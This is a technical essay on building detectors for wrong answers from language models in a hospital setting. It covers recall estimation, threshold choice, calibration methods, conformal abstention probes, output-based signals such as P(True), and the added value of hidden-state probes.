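A hospital needs labelled wrong answers to measure a detector's recall. If the detector catches 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Catching 180 of 200 narrows the interval to between 85% and 93%. When one answer in ten is wrong, the hospital would have to label about 200 answers to find 20 wrong ones, and about 2,000 to find 200. At ten minutes per label and $130 an hour, labelling 2,000 answers would cost about $43,000.

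Labelling only the answers with high error scores would be cheaper, but it would miss the low-scoring errors on which recall depends.

Choosing the cut-off on the same answers used to measure recall also makes recall look higher, on average, than it will be on new ones. Suppose a researcher ranks 20 wrong answers by score and puts the cut-off at the 18th highest. The detector catches 90% of those 20, but on average only 18/21, or 86%, of new wrong answers. A cut-off at the k-th highest of n scores gives an average recall of k/(n + 1), so to average 90%, the researcher would need the 19th highest score. Even then, recall on new wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99%, depending on which 20 were in the sample. With fewer than nine wrong answers, even a cut-off at the lowest score gives an average recall below 90%.

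These calculations assume that new answers resemble the labelled ones. Mishra and colleagues' probes give the probability that a statement is correct, so a system would flag statements that score below a cut-off. For each writing style, they found the cut-off that maximised the share of correct statements accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected. For Llama-3-8B, this was 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.97 on patient-style questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial questions.

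This swing may come partly from the method, because the researchers used a different layer for each style and chose each cut-off using the test questions. Many of the probabilities were also close to 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off between those extremes changed few decisions. For Llama, the best cut-offs raised accuracy by only 0.025 to 0.055 over a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

But the fixed cut-off affected the models very differently. On 200 textbook statements, half of them wrong, it flagged 100 for Llama and 107 for Gemma-3-4B. On clinical notes, the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that it flagged only 51 for Llama, missing 65 of the 100 wrong statements, and 185 for Gemma, including 89 of the 100 correct ones. A hospital that set its cut-off on textbook questions could end up with a detector that flags almost everything or misses most errors.

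### Turning scores into probabilities

With a calibrated probability of error for each answer, a hospital can use costs to set the cut-off for checking. If a check costs C and a missed error costs H on average, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above C/H. Ten minutes of a practitioner's time costs about $22, so if a missed error costs $1,000, the cut-off is 2.2%. This assumes that the reviewer always recognises the error. If reviewers recognise only a fifth of errors, as single annotators did in Cecil and Freedman's study, the cut-off rises to about 11%.

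Logistic regression already produces a number between 0 and 1, but the number may be badly calibrated. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of statements that were correct, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |share correct in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

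where n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as well calibrated.

Mishra and colleagues tested two common corrections, which they fitted on one half of the held-out data and tested on the other. Platt scaling passes the score s through another logistic function,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))),

and chooses a and b to fit the labels. A small a pulls overconfident predictions towards the middle. Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. Suppose four statements have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the second and fourth are correct. Isotonic regression gives them probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It can follow a curve of almost any shape, but with little data it may assign a probability of 0 or 1 on the strength of a single example.

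The table shows the average calibration error over the four models.

| Style | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Without correction, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. The probes may have been so overconfident partly because they were weakly regularised, with only 800 training texts each to fit at least 2,304 weights.

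Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small sample, but it did almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook questions, where the sample was just as small. Another possible reason is that the correction does not carry over between styles. It is unclear from the paper whether they fitted a separate correction for each style or applied the one from textbook questions to all four.

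After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had a calibration error below 0.05. This is weak evidence of poor calibration, because each test half contained only about 100 statements. With 100 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an error of about 0.10 by chance. The textbook result of 0.086 is therefore compatible with good calibration, but a hospital would need many more labeled statements to confirm it.

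Calibration does not improve the ranking. For a statistics question about p-values, the Llama probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling made these less extreme, at 0.795 and 0.249, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

A calibrated score also depends on how common errors are. Half of the statements in this benchmark were wrong. If a detector calibrated on such data gives an 80% chance of error, the odds of error are 4 to 1. If only one answer in ten is wrong in practice, those odds fall by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance.

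A probability averaged over layers still needs its own calibration, even if each layer's probability is already calibrated. The average is less extreme than the most confident of the probabilities, which can reduce overconfidence, but averaging calibrated probabilities tends to produce an underconfident result. The main comparisons between averages and single layers used AUROC, which does not measure calibration, so they cannot show whether averaging improved it.

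### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

A detector can also refer an answer to a person instead of classifying it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe, sAwMIL, that classifies statements as true, false or neither, and gives no classification when its confidence is low. They trained it on statements about city locations, word definitions and the uses of medicines. The "neither" statements contain invented names, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", so a model cannot have learned whether they are true.

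sAwMIL combines three linear classifiers, one for each label. They read the hidden states of all tokens in a statement at one layer, and training selects the tokens with the strongest signal. A final step turns their scores into three probabilities that add up to 1.

To decide when to abstain, the researchers used split conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off on labelled examples kept out of training. For medicines, they had 1,327 of these calibration statements. The method works as follows:

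1. For each calibration statement, compute how poorly the correct label y fits: s(y) = [1 − (p(y) − the largest other probability)] / 2.
2. Find the value q that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new statement, compute s for all three labels and keep the labels with a score of at most q.
4. If exactly one label remains, output it. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose a new statement has probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. Their scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. If q is 0.4, only "true" remains and the probe outputs it. If q is 0.78, "true" and "false" both remain, so the probe abstains.

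Conformal prediction does not need calibrated probabilities. If new statements come from the same source as the calibration statements, the set of remaining labels will contain the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. (The rule of using the 19th of 20 scores as a cut-off is a simple case of the same method.)

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe this as a 90% chance that a label the probe outputs is correct, but the general guarantee is weaker. Suppose 600 of 1,000 statements get a single label and 400 get two, one of which is always correct. The sets may miss the correct label 100 times, and all 100 misses could fall among the single labels. Only 500 of the 600 labels the probe outputs, or 83%, would then be correct.

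The sAwMIL probe was tested on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its score was the correlation between predicted and true labels (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect predictions), multiplied by the share of statements on which it did not abstain. It scored above 0.70 in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the chat version of Gemma-7B on the medicines dataset.

Conformal prediction helped an ordinary probe much less. The researchers added it to a difference-of-means probe trained only on true and false statements, and counted anything outside the conformal range as "neither". On word definitions, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this method labelled only 7% of the statements with invented words as "neither". The probe gave most of the others scores that looked as normal as those of real statements. A detector for medical answers could likewise give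 a confident score to an answer about a drug that the model has never encountered.

Training on "neither" examples fixes this for invented names, but invented names may be easier to recognise than real facts the model hasn't learned. There is some evidence that the signal extends to real terms, as statements about moniliasis, an uncommon name for a yeast infection, fell close to the "neither" region in Llama-3-8B.

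The method still works less well on a new subject. Probes trained on word definitions had an average correlation of 0.72 on medicines, and probes trained on cities had 0.62, even though these figures come from the best layer for each test. A conformal guarantee would not hold on a new subject, because it requires new statements to resemble the calibration data.

The classifiers for true and false worked best in the third quarter of the layers in most networks, while the "neither" classifier often worked well much earlier. A detector that used an early layer to identify unfamiliar names and a later one to classify statements as true or false might therefore be better at abstaining when it should. This benefit would be separate from the AUROC gain from averaging, and nobody appears to have tested for it.

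### Signals that need no access to activations

Probes have to compete with signals that a user can get from a model's output. Mishra and colleagues compared their probes with three of these, using the same question about whether a medical answer is correct:

- Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged over a reply of up to 20 tokens.
- Self-consistency is the share of three randomly sampled replies that agree with the model's most likely reply.
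- P(True), a method from a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, is the probability the model gives to "Yes" as its first token, divided by the total for "Yes" and "No".

The table shows the AUROC of each, averaged over the four writing styles.

| Model | Probe | P(True) | Self-consistency | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
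| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The probe clearly beat entropy and self-consistency, but P(True), which needs no training labels, matched it on the two larger models. The comparison also seems biased toward the probe, because its averages on the three unfamiliar styles match those from a test that included reworded versions of its training questions. On questions kept out of training, changing the style lowered the probe's performance by 0.095 and P(True)'s by 0.063. That would put the probe at about 0.69 and P(True) at about 0.70 on the unfamiliar styles.

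Mishra and colleagues argue that the probe's remaining advantage is that it works before the model generates any reply. But the model computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the end of the same pass through the prompt, so the probe saves only the computation in the layers after the one it reads.

The gap was much larger in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, with a mean AUROC of 0.660 for P(True) and 0.952 for the oracle-layer probe. Their main comparison used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may be worse at judging answers on request. A trained probe can also learn artefacts of the benchmark, while P(True) involves no such training, so part of the gap may come from those artefacts rather than from better error detection.

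A hospital with few labels could therefore start with P(True) and use those labels to set a cut-off and check recall. But P(True), like semantic entropy, can miss errors that the model makes confidently.

### What hidden states add to the output

A hospital that can read activations can combine these signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (October 2026) asked how much a hidden state improves a detector that already uses five other kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. To build this baseline, they trained a logistic regression on each kind and another to combine the scores. They then added the score of a probe on one layer, chosen in advance at 70% of the model's depth.

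Both their tasks concerned cybersecurity. In the first, the model had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. In the second, the model answered multiple-choice questions. The table shows AUROCs.

| Task | Model | Output and prompt | Hidden state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
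| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

The hidden-state probe did better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but it improved on the baseline far less for identifiers. Llama's gain was 0.004 on identifiers and 0.039 on multiple choice (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). A high AUROC for a probe alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the probe would improve an existing detector.

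The small gain is still useful. If the scores were normally distributed, moving from 0.971 to 0.975 would reduce false alarms in the example of 1,000 answers from 72 to 61, and the gain on multiple choice would reduce them from 536 to 469.

The baseline for identifiers may be unusually strong because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.983, so it may mostly have learned which ones were fake. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how well the detectors would handle unseen identifiers.

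The gain on multiple choice depended on how much of the output the baseline used. For Llama, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline used only the text of the chosen option and 0.039 when it also used the model's full response, which often explained the choice. Studies that compare a probe with a single output signal may therefore overstate how much the activations add.

Medical examination questions are more like the multiple-choice task than like the recall of identifiers, so a gain of a few hundredths is a reasonable guess for them. That guess is untested, and so is whether averaging over layers would add more than using a single layer. The detectors had about 1,750 labelled multiple-choice answers per model. With 200, both the hidden-state probe and the classifiers that read the text would be less accurate.

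The choice of method often depends on access before accuracy, because customers normally can't read a closed model's activations. The developer could run a probe and share the score. If it doesn't, a hospital can use P(True) when the provider reveals token probabilities. If the provider returns only text, the hospital can approximate P(True) by asking for a yes-or-no verdict many times and counting the replies, or it can sample several answers and check whether they agree.
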